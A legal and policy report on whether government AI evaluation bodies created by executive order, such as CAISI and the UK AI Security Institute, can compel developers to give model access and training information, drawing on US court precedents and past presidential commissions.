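# Can Government AI Evaluation Bodies Created by Executive Action Compel Developers to Give Access and Information?

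## What evaluation bodies do and where an agency's power to compel comes from

Since late 2023, several governments have set up small technical units, called evaluation bodies in this report, to test the most advanced AI models, often before release. They look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and for weak safeguards, meaning the training and filters that should stop a model from giving that help. Most were created by executive action, that is, by an executive order, a ministerial decision or an instruction inside a department, with no new act of the legislature. This raises the question of whether, when a developer refuses to cooperate, the body can legally compel it to hand over a model or disclose how it trained one.

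An AI evaluation body created by executive action usually cannot compel developers to give access or information unless a statute gives it that power. Governments without such a statute have still obtained a good deal of access.

The main evaluation body in the United States is CAISI, a unit of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It now has a longer name with the acronym CAISSI, ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, leads the classified benchmarking of models' cyber skills under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) dates from November 2023 and tests models from largely the same American developers. The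 EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception among the large bodies because it is backed by legislation, the EU's AI Act. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar organisations in 10 other countries, including France and Japan.

### What testers ask for

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts model access by how much of the model's inner workings the tester can see. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers, much as a customer does. The developer can make this far more revealing, for instance by switching off the filters around the model, showing its raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), or supplying a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse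 requests. Grey-box access exposes part of the model's inner workings. The tester might see how probable the model rated each possible next word, or might fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data the tester chooses. White-box access exposes everything, including the model's internal activations and its gradients (the signals that steer its training).

None of this requires the developer to hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it. A developer can offer deep access through an interface on its own servers, or let testers work on its premises. OpenMined, which builds privacy tools, has also tested secure enclaves, protected hardware that shields each side's secrets from the other, with Anthropic and UK AISI. So far it has done so only on small, non-production systems, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026),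 in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A legal demand for a copy of the weights is therefore much more burdensome than a demand for a few weeks of supervised use, though both are demands for access to the model.

Testers also want to know what went into the training data, how the developer will deploy the model, what the developer's own tests found, and which safety measures are in place. They might ask only for a list of topics the developer kept out of the training data, or, more intrusively, for a full breakdown of the datasets or transcripts of the company's staff trying to make the model fail. Answering the more intrusive requests could show a competitor how the developer works, so even a company with nothing to hide has a decent reason to be reluctant.

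Evaluation bodies also want enough time to test a model. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A tester with ordinary access and a week to work can miss some of a model's capabilities. If the model declines a question or answers it badly, the tester may be unable to tell whether it lacks the skill or its safeguards interfered. The tester can also try only a tiny part of what users could type, so the result depends heavily on how good the prompts are. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks on a model's internals uncovered dangerous capabilities that prompting had missed entirely.

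Evaluators need some information that testing a model cannot provide. Brundage and colleagues give an example in which the shallowest type of audit, three weeks of queries through an API (the interface through which other software uses a model), finds no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Such an audit cannot detect a capability that takes sophisticated effort to draw out, a training run that the company never mentioned, or deliberate concealment. Detecting the last two depends mostly on records and staff, so the same proposal would give auditors records of computing use, incident reports, decision logs and interviews with staff. The lack of compulsory power (legal power to demand documents, testimony or access, with a penalty or court order for refusal) probably matters most here, because giving government testers a login is a smaller concession for a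 company than opening its decision logs.

Voluntary testing gives CAISI at least one kind of access that customers don't have. In May 2026 its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* does not mention training data or access to model internals.

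### Creating an office and giving it power

A president or minister can usually create an office alone, because executives run departments and can assign staff, set tasks and spend money that the legislature has already granted. UK AISI needed no act of Parliament. In November 2023 Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, presented Parliament with a policy paper on the new body. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes the institute as "not a regulator", gives it no responsibility for release decisions and proposes voluntary channels for sharing information. The institute could hire researchers, rent computers, sign agreements and publish results, as a university laboratory can.

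Power over a private party differs from power within the government because it changes what someone outside the government must do. In the United States, confusion between the two often starts with executive orders, which look like laws and are reported like them. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) describes an executive order as the president's public announcement of policy goals, together with directives to executive branch officials and agencies. It binds officials such as the Secretary of Commerce but does not, by itself, bind private developers such as OpenAI. The paper concerns a December 2025 order against state AI laws, and makes the parallel point that the president generally cannot cancel a state's law by decree.

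An executive order can still affect companies when the president uses it to direct an official to exercise a power that Congress has already granted. The model reviews under Executive Order 14409 have little such statutory backing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agencies ask developers for 30 days of access to a new system before it goes to "other trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure companies, and that the scheme does not require licensing or preclearance. It also notes that major developers may decline to take part.

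The Administrative Procedure Act, the statute on how federal agencies conduct their business, bars an agency from imposing a reporting requirement, an inspection or any other investigative demand "except as authorized by law" (5 U.S.C. § 555(c), reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*). The section itself grants no authority to make such demands, so an agency needs another source of authority, usually its founding statute.

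A founding statute typically names the agency, defines which companies it covers, lists the agency's powers and sets the penalties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is an example from AI. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office called DIGIT will oversee them, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). None of those duties requires developers to let the state test a model, so based on this list, DIGIT could demand an incident report but would need some further authority to demand access.

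CAISI has no equivalent. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that no statute sets out CAISI's current responsibilities and that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to it.

### The tools of compulsion

When legislatures do grant compulsory power, it tends to come in a few standard forms.

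- A subpoena is an order to produce documents or to appear and testify. A US agency generally needs a court to make it stick. If the company contests the subpoena, a judge upholds it as far as it accords with law and orders compliance, and only defiance of that order brings punishment for contempt. A company with a serious legal objection can therefore get a ruling before it faces that punishment.

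- An information order requires a company to write something down: to answer questions or file reports, sometimes on a schedule. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute, lets the president collect information from industry for national defense, and the Biden administration relied on it for AI.

- An inspection sends officials to look for themselves, at premises, at records or, in principle, at a running model.

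- A licence condition works the other way round. The company needs permission before it may do something, and the agency attaches terms to the permission. The federal definition is broad: in CounselStack's *United States Code · Title 5*, "license" takes in any approval, registration or "other form of permission", and licensing includes setting conditions. For an evaluator this is probably the strongest tool, since officials need not chase a developer who refuses. The developer simply cannot proceed.

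- A fine is the price of refusing. Under the RAISE Act it can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company right at the law's revenue threshold, a first fine would cost at most 0.2% of a year's sales, so the deterrent may owe more to publicity than to the money.

### Getting access without a power of one's own

An evaluation body that has none of these tools can still obtain access, and there are four main ways of doing it.

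The most common basis for access is consent. The developer agrees to testing because it wants the findings, a better reputation or good relations with the government. CAISI's agreements and nearly all of UK AISI's work depend on consent. But the developer can withdraw it, or someone with more power over the developer can intervene. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, access returned only after 17 days. Two months later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. It listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework.

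The UK's Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has made the case for continuing to rely on developers' consent. Asked in December whether the law should force developers to allow independent tests, he said a legal requirement might make Britain lose access to frontier models altogether, as Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports. This worry is reasonable for a country that hosts few of the developers, but it applies much less to the United States, because an American company would find it far harder to cut off the American government.

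Contracts give a government firmer power, because it can make testing a condition of buying an AI system. A developer that refuses loses the sale, and the government has a legal claim against one that agrees and then breaks the terms. Brundage and colleagues recommend putting audit requirements into public procurement, with the strictest ones for uses such as health and defense. At present, contracts more often favour the developer. Companies that give outside testers access typically do so on terms set case by case, which the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, the scope and what the testers publish.

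A government can also use another agency's statute. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model. CAISI sits in the same department, but Transformer found that it was only peripherally involved. Export law is also poorly suited to compelling access, because it lets officials stop a company from supplying a product but does not give them a right to examine and test it. Officials can still offer to lift the restriction in return for access, which puts them in a strong bargaining position.

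That shades into pressure, where officials cite no power and the company complies because it fears what might follow. On 29 September 2026 technology executives signed the White House Accord, a pledge of internal risk reviews and external audits. Trump described their commitment as "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Two weeks later, the title of an article by Conner (2026) in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described a framework that is voluntary on paper as a licensing system in practice. Pressure is the hardest of the four to document because when a company gives way early, there is no order to challenge and often no public record of what officials said.

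Whether an episode shows that an agency can compel a developer depends on what officials demanded, what authority they relied on, and what consequences the developer would face for refusing. Refusal might lead to a contempt finding, a fine, a blocked release, a lost sale, or no consequence. If no developer refused, the episode didn't test the agency's authority, even if the government got extensive access.

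Two 2026 schemes involving the NSA show why the source of an agency's power matters. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps to run the 30-day review, and a developer that declines to take part breaks no law. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler on 10 November, would also give the NSA 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would have to provide the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, and could generally deploy it only after acting on the NSA's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A developer that refused could not lawfully release its model.

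## How US courts treat executive action without a statute

When a president acts without Congress, American judges usually start from a 1952 case about steel mills. In late 1951 the steel companies and their workers disagreed over new contracts. Federal mediators and a wage board could not settle the dispute, and the union called a national strike for 9 April 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and nearly all their weapons contained steel. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, President Truman signed Executive Order 10340, which directed the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's mills and keep them running.

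The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer, arguing that neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution allowed the seizure. The government replied that the president had inherent power to prevent a national catastrophe. On 30 April a district judge ordered Sawyer to stop, but an appeals court suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court quickly took the case and ruled for the companies, six to three, on 2 June, 55 days after Truman signed the seizure order.

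In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government did not claim that a statute authorised the order. Two laws let the president take property on certain conditions, but the administration had not met those conditions, and its lawyers called the procedure in one of the laws, the Defense Production Act, too cumbersome for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had also rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants in labour emergencies. Black did not accept that the president's constitutional command of the armed forces includes the power to take private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production. He also objected that Truman's order was written like a statute, with a preamble of reasons, a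 policy and an official empowered to write further rules.

Black's rule is stricter than the one most of his colleagues held. According to Louis Fisher's encyclopedia entry, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, only Black and William O. Douglas insisted on specific authority for a seizure, and the five justices who agreed with Black's result each wrote their own opinion. Later courts have relied most on Robert Jackson's.

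### Jackson's three categories

Justice Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about the subject. He called the grouping somewhat over-simplified, and it has three parts:

- Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, because it combines his own powers with everything Congress can delegate, and anyone who challenges him carries a heavy burden.

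- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president then has only his own independent powers, but Jackson saw a "zone of twilight" where he and Congress may share authority, and where a passive Congress may in practice invite him to act. He expected events to decide such cases more than abstract theory.

- The act is incompatible with what Congress wants, whether Congress has put that in words or only implied it. The president's power is then "at its lowest ebb", and he can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the matter.

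The government had conceded that Congress never authorized the steel seizure. Jackson also refused to treat Congress as silent, because it had already enacted three statutory policies for taking over property and Truman had used none of them. He therefore placed the seizure in the category where the president's power is at its "lowest ebb," even though no statute expressly barred the president from seizing a steel mill.

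Two other passages in Jackson's opinion bear on orders about dangerous technology. He would give the president the widest latitude to command the armed forces against the outside world, but not when that power is "turned inward" on a lawful domestic dispute. He was also wary of emergencies as a source of power, since the framers knew about emergencies and made almost no special provision for them. He suspected they had foreseen that emergency powers would tend to "kindle emergencies".

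### Agencies need a grant too

A president gets some powers directly from the Constitution, but a federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it. The case usually cited for this is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986). The FCC, the federal telecoms regulator, had issued orders on how quickly telephone companies should write off the cost of their equipment, and it claimed that those orders overrode state rules. State utility commissions challenged the claim, and the Court sided with them, five to two. The FCC's founding statute gave it broad authority over interstate service but expressly barred it from regulating service within a state, and Justice William Brennan wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers some. The FCC lost despite having a detailed statute and a long history as a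 regulator, so CAISI, which has no such statute, would start from a much weaker position.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) concerns what follows legally when Congress knows about a programme, funds it and does not object. It is the closest of the older cases to that of an evaluation body because a department had set up the programme itself.

William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and the general manager of a company that made equipment for the Navy. The company's contracts required it to keep out anyone the armed services would not clear. In April 1953 the Secretary of the Navy wrote, without holding a hearing, that Greene's access to classified information was inconsistent with national security. The company had no other work for him and let him go, and he could not find another job in his field. When he finally got a hearing, the case against him was largely about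 his former wife's Communist sympathies. It came from informants whom neither he nor the members of the clearance board had met.

Chief Justice Earl Warren's opinion for the Court found that neither the president nor Congress had authorized the programme. It did not decide whether such a programme was constitutional, or whether the president could have created it alone. The Defense Department had set it up by internal directives. The government cited two executive orders, but they only told agencies to keep classified information away from unauthorized people. It also cited statutes, but they only showed that Congress knew military secrets existed. Finally, it argued that Congress had authorized the programme by continuing to fund it. Warren answered that the appropriation reimbursed workers for lost wages, and that the committee approving it had heard almost nothing about how the hearings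 worked. He wrote that Congress and the president had to choose such procedures explicitly, or administrators would settle constitutional questions by default.

The ruling requires explicit approval only when a programme does serious harm in a constitutionally doubtful way. Warren said the Court would readily have inferred authority for a clearance programme that let people confront their accusers. Justice Tom Clark, dissenting, thought the case was simple because nobody has a right to see military secrets and Greene's employer had agreed by contract to exclude uncleared staff. He also thought a time of national emergency was a strange moment to strike the programme down. Two years later, in *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the Supreme Court let a naval commander bar a cook, Rachel Brawner, from a government gun factory without a hearing. The justices described Greene, by contrast,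 as an engineer working for a private contractor on private property. A model on its developer's own servers looks more like Greene's case than Brawner's.

In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a department that writes its demands into formal regulations must still connect them to something Congress has enacted. President Johnson's Executive Order 11246 of 1965 required government contractors to offer equal employment opportunities, and Labor Department rules made them report on their workforces. In May 1975 a defense agency told Chrysler that outsiders had asked for records on its plant in Newark, Delaware, and that it would release them. Chrysler sued on the day set for the release. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential business information unless the law authorizes it, so the case depended on whether the department's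 disclosure rules counted as law.

Justice William Rehnquist, writing for a unanimous Court, held that they did not. A regulation has the force of law only if it rests on a grant of legislative power from Congress. The Secretary of Labor had cited the executive order, but none of the statutes that might have authorized the order concerned publishing trade secrets. The department also could not rely on the "housekeeping" statute that lets department heads run their own affairs, and the Secretary had skipped the required public notice and comment. Rehnquist added that the grant need not be specific, so long as a court can reasonably conclude that Congress contemplated rules of that kind.

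A Commerce Department rule that cited only an executive order would have the same defect. Chrysler's case also helps explain why a company might voluntarily hand over sensitive material. The Trade Secrets Act still covers that material, and the company can ask a court to review a decision to release it.

An executive order can do far more inside the government. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order and told agency heads to give it full access to their unclassified records. Unions and a retirees' group sued over its access to Social Security data, relying mainly on the Privacy Act, and in April 2025 a federal judge in Maryland restricted that access. On 6 June 2025 the Supreme Court lifted the restriction over the objections of three justices. The Court's order applied only until the appeals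 ended and did not decide whether the access was lawful. The records were already in government hands, so the case is little help to an evaluation body seeking records from a private company that refuses to share them.

### Orders that survived because of a contract

For decades, executive orders have bound private companies that sell to the government. The best example is Executive Order 11246, which stood for nearly 60 years until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Its text, as reproduced by the U.S. Department of Transportation, required contractors to open their accounts to government investigators. Contractors that broke the rules could lose the contract and their eligibility for others. In Chrysler Corp. v. Brown, Justice Rehnquist wrote that the source of congressional authority for the order was somewhat obscure, and he listed several possibilities without choosing one.

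Courts have upheld some conditions that the executive branch placed on federally funded work without explicit authorization from Congress. In *Contractors Association of Eastern Pennsylvania v. Secretary of Labor* (1971), building contractors challenged the Philadelphia Plan, which required bidders on federally assisted construction projects to commit to goals for hiring minority workers in skilled trades. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Justice Jackson's categories of presidential power and upheld the plan because the government had an interest in a wide pool of labour for projects it was paying for, and the court found no statute that prohibited the plan. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit, which hears many cases against federal agencies, upheld President Carter's order denying large contracts to companies that ignored his wage and price guidelines. It relied on a 1949 procurement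 statute that lets the president pursue economy and efficiency in government buying, and required only a sufficiently close connection between that goal and the order.

In 1981, the Fourth Circuit held that the Labor Department had gone beyond any legislative grant of authority in applying Executive Order 11246 to Liberty Mutual. The company sold workers' compensation insurance to federal contractors, and the department treated it as a subcontractor that had to keep records and meet affirmative action requirements. An AI developer whose model reaches an agency only through another company's software could similarly argue that no statute authorizes applying such an order to it.

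An order can also fail because it conflicts with another statute, as in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996). President Clinton had barred agencies from signing larger contracts with employers that permanently replaced striking workers. Business groups sued Labor Secretary Robert Reich, and the government argued that the procurement statute left the matter to the president's discretion, so courts could not review it. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, holding that courts can stop officials from carrying out an unlawful order even when no statute gives the challenger a right to sue. It struck down Clinton's order because federal labour law leaves employers free to hire permanent replacements.

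Courts have recently been less willing to side with the president. When President Biden required federal contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19, several appeals courts kept the requirement blocked while the Ninth Circuit sided with him. He withdrew it in 2023, before the Supreme Court resolved the disagreement. The 1970s cases still help a president, but they don't give him unlimited authority.

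### Major questions and the 2026 tariff ruling

In most modern disputes the president does have a statute, and the argument is over how far to stretch it. Over the past few years the Supreme Court has built up what it calls the major questions doctrine. When an official claims a power of great economic or political significance, the doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress, and vague words that might just about cover the power are not enough. The government lost all of these cases:

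| Case | What Congress had authorized | What officials claimed it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama Association of Realtors (2021) | Rules needed to stop the spread of communicable disease | Nationwide limits on evictions |
| NFIB v. OSHA (2022) | Ensuring safe and healthful working conditions | A vaccine mandate covering 84 million people |
| West Virginia v. EPA (2022) | Setting the "best system of emission reduction" | A national shift away from coal power |
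| Biden v. Nebraska (2023) | Waiving or modifying student aid rules in an emergency | Cancelling $430 billion of student debt |

The tariff case that followed was larger than any of them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the importation of foreign property, among other things. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and cited that word as authority for tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. Small businesses and 12 states sued.

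In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The vote was 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax and that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress. IEEPA lists nine things a president may do, and none mentions tariffs or duties. When Congress delegates tariff powers, it uses those words and attaches limits, such as a 15% cap or a 150-day expiry. In nearly half a century, no earlier president had found a tariff power in the statute.

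Six justices agreed on that reading, but only three (Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett) relied on the major questions doctrine. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Gorsuch replied that what Kagan called context looked remarkably like the doctrine under another name. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026) counts four separate opinions that embrace the doctrine, each in a different way. It is unclear what the doctrine now requires in a case with lower stakes, but none of the six votes gives much support to a government relying on a vague statute.

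Roberts, writing for himself, Gorsuch and Barrett, rejected the government's two proposed exceptions to the doctrine, one for emergency statutes and one for foreign affairs. Both would matter for an order about AI. His answer on foreign affairs was fairly specific to tariffs, since the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime, and he did not decide how the doctrine applies to other powers that touch foreign affairs. Brett Kavanaugh, in a dissent that Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined, would have accepted a foreign affairs exception.

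Commentators differ on how far the ruling goes. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the holding narrow but significant, which seems right because the Court expressly declined to define the rest of the president's power to regulate imports. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* describes a deeper change, in which judges no longer assume that the president may fill the gap when a statute is silent on foreign matters. That may prove correct, but three votes for a tariff-specific answer are weak evidence for it.

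### Deference on national security

The best precedent for a president who acts without clear authority is probably *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To end the Iranian hostage crisis, the United States agreed to suspend private claims against Iran in American courts and send them to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court found that IEEPA did not authorize the suspension but upheld it anyway, largely because Congress had long gone along with presidents settling such claims. The president therefore won a case in Jackson's zone of twilight. In the tariff case, though, Roberts called the decision exceedingly narrow and quoted at length from its warnings against reading it broadly.

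Courts also defer to the executive on military secrets. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not second-guess the denial of a security clearance. It said courts have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on the executive in national security affairs unless Congress has provided otherwise. Clark's view in Greene's case therefore gained more support in later years than his lone dissent suggests.

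If the government demanded access to an AI model, it would say that a model able to find vulnerabilities in military networks is a national security matter, and judges would probably accept its factual claims about the danger. But Egan was about who may see the government's own secrets, whereas in a testing dispute the government would be asking to see the developer's. Jackson's distinction between power used abroad and power used at home probably counts against the government, unless officials can show a strong foreign element. The 2026 litigation over the administration's actions against Anthropic also involves national security claims, but officials there invoked statutes.

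### The test for a demand for information

Even an agency with investigative powers can demand only certain information. The test comes from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to file reports showing how they were complying with a court decree against price-fixing, and Morton Salt refused. The Supreme Court sided with the commission, saying that a court should enforce an administrative demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

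An agency with a statute can easily pass this test. Jackson compared the commission's power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion, or just because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. An evaluator with such a power would not need evidence that a model was dangerous before asking about it. Without a statute, however, the evaluator fails the requirement of authority, no matter how precise and relevant its questions are. A court might also ask whether a power to demand reports extends to a running model. Morton Salt had to report in writing what it had done, whereas giving testers a version of a model without safeguards is closer to opening a factory for inspection, and Congress usually grants inspection powers separately.

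### How a company can challenge an order

A company's simplest option is to refuse the demand and wait. If officials cannot impose a penalty themselves, they must ask a court to enforce the demand, and the company can then argue that they lack authority. This suits a company that has little to lose by displeasing officials.

A company that fears the consequences of refusing can comply under protest, sue the cabinet secretary carrying out the order, and ask for an early injunction, as the steel companies did. To get the injunction, it has to show harm that money could not repair later. In the steel case, the government argued that the owners could claim compensation. The Court rejected this argument because the damage from a government takeover of a going business would be hard or impossible to measure. A developer could make a similar argument about its model weights, since a court could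 not make them secret again once they had been copied to someone else's computers.

Such a suit usually relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside agency action that exceeds the agency's statutory authority. The president is not an agency under the Act, so the suit targets the department that carries out the order. Where the Act does not apply, a company can bring an ultra vires claim, a claim that an official exceeded their legal powers, as the business groups did against Reich. That route has become harder. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass in football and said they are reserved for cases where an agency exceeds its powers and violates a specific statutory prohibition.

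A company can lose on procedure even when it is right on the law. The two small businesses in the Learning Resources suit won an injunction in a federal district court in Washington. The Supreme Court agreed with them about the tariffs but ordered their case dismissed, because Congress had given such disputes to the Court of International Trade. The judgment that struck down the tariffs came from the case that the other challengers had filed in that court. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), judges have also generally had to limit injunctions to the parties in the case, so one developer's victory would not automatically protect its rivals.

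### A hypothetical order for CAISI

Suppose a president, dissatisfied with voluntary testing, orders the Secretary of Commerce to make every frontier developer give CAISI each new model 30 days before release, with the safeguards removed and a description of the training data. A developer that refuses may not release the model. How would the order fare under Jackson's categories?

The government would first try to show that Congress had authorized the order. The statutes on CAISI's parent agency, NIST, would give it little support, because Congress has mostly told NIST to do research, set measurement standards and support voluntary guidelines. The Defense Production Act would better support the questions about training data, but the government would find it harder to use the Act's power to collect information to make a developer hand over a working model, and harder still to ban a model's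 release.

IEEPA's verbs include "investigate" and "direct and compel", and a separate clause lets the president require reports on the transactions it covers. Testing a model fits the ordinary meaning of "investigate" much better than imposing a tax fits "regulate". But the statute applies only to property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and only when an emergency comes mainly from abroad. The government could argue that a developer's foreign investors or customers satisfy the foreign-interest requirement. But if an order covered every American model because some have foreign connections, many judges would see it as another attempt to find a large power in a few general words. A narrower order, limited to a developer's dealings with named foreign customers, would stand a better chance.

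It is less clear whether the major questions doctrine would apply. A month's delay for a handful of companies is minor compared with cancelling $430 billion of student debt, but a government veto over the release of a technology that more than a billion people use is a significant power. The release ban therefore probably puts the whole order at more risk than the testing does.

If no statute fits, the government can argue that Congress has been silent, which would leave the president in the zone of twilight. This argument has some force, because Congress has considered bills on AI testing without passing one, and Jackson thought such inertia might invite a president to act. But the president would still need some power of his own to rely on, most likely command of the armed forces or the conduct of foreign affairs. Neither gives him much authority over a company in California selling software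 to Americans. A judge might rule differently during an attack with an AI system, at least for a few weeks.

The developer would answer that Congress has not been silent, because the Administrative Procedure Act bars investigative demands not "authorized by law". If that provision applies, the president's power is at its lowest ebb, since the order tells the Commerce Department to do what Congress has said agencies may not do. The government would reply that an executive order is itself law for this purpose. Chrysler's case is a strong answer, because the Court held that even formal regulations need a link to a grant of authority from Congress. The bar on investigative demands would also give the developer the specific prohibition that an ultra vires claim now seems to need. Congress could weaken the president's position further by voting down a mandatory testing bill, much as its 1947 vote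 counted against Truman, though a bill that stayed in committee would count for much less.

The order would therefore most likely fail against a developer that fought it. *AI Regulation in Development* (Haug Partners, 2026) raises the same doubt about Executive Order 14409, noting that the president may lack the power to compel participation without new legislation. A president also cannot create a crime or a fine by executive order. If a developer released its model on day one, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to stop it, and the judge would ask which statute the developer had broken. The developer could also raise First and Fifth Amendment objections, which would apply even to an act of Congress.

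A well-advised president would probably order federal agencies to buy AI models only from developers that had given CAISI access, and leave private releases unrestricted. Under the contractor cases, that order would have a respectable chance of being upheld if the testing were clearly connected to what the government is buying, for example by addressing the security of the systems in which agencies would use the model.

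## Presidential commissions that needed information: Three Mile Island, Deepwater Horizon and election data

American presidents often respond to a disaster or controversy by setting up a temporary commission by executive order. Such a commission is in much the same legal position as CAISI, because the order cannot oblige a company or a state to answer its questions. Such commissions needed information from unwilling or nervous parties in 1979, 2010 and 2017, and only the 1979 commission got subpoena power.

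### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the loss of cooling water severely damaged the reactor core. On 11 April, *Executive Order 12130* (Carter, 1979) set up a commission of up to twelve people to investigate and explain the accident. Its chairman, John Kemeny, was a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, and he knew almost nothing about nuclear engineering.

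Congress gave the Kemeny Commission the power to compel testimony and evidence six weeks after Carter created it. *Public Law 96-12* (1979), which Carter signed on 23 May, let the commission demand sworn testimony and "any evidence" from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, or from any other person, including state and local governments. Federal courts could enforce these demands at the Attorney General's request. The commission could also compel witnesses to give answers that might incriminate them, but only with the Attorney General's approval and under the usual immunity rules.

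A separate clause let the commission order an inspection of the Three Mile Island plant only. Congress evidently thought that the power to demand evidence did not clearly include the power to inspect a plant.

The commission first used its new powers to question the plant's operators and their supervisors under oath. In a talk published as *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, Kemeny (1979) recalled that early reports had blamed the operators, who had cut back the emergency cooling water, and that the commissioners had been inclined to agree. Every operator testified that nobody had prepared him for such an accident, and none changed his account under hard questioning. The commissioners then turned their attention from the equipment to the people and organisations around it, and hired a tougher legal staff.

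The new chief counsel, Stanley Gorinson, advised Kemeny to sign subpoenas for every document a company held about the damaged reactor. When Kemeny heard a guess that this would bring in 100,000 pages, he told Gorinson he was out of his mind, but he signed. The utility that ran the plant received its subpoena on 4 June, the day Gorinson took over. On 15 June it handed over papers about the plant's commercial operation and news releases, and the following week it handed over a consultants' report and training material.

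A memo written 13 months before Three Mile Island changed the commission's view of the accident more than any other document. In a similar incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, a valve stuck open and operators turned off the emergency water because a gauge suggested there was too much of it. Dunn, an engineer at the reactor supplier Babcock & Wilcox, worked out that the gauge could show plenty of water while the core was almost empty, and wrote the memo to urge the company to warn operators. Colleagues questioned it, passed it on and let it drop, and the warning went out two weeks after the accident. Kemeny's lawyers found the memo in a huge pile of the company's papers.

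Sworn testimony then showed how the memo had got lost. Two Babcock & Wilcox managers had discussed it at a coffee machine. One testified that he had called Dunn absolutely right, while the other testified that he had heard his colleague say everything was perfectly all right.

The staff of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island took more than 150 depositions, reviewed hundreds of thousands of pages and supported 12 days of public hearings, according to the commission's *Commission Operations and Methodology*. The commission delivered its findings on 30 October 1979, about five months after it received its powers. It made 44 recommendations but could not enforce them.

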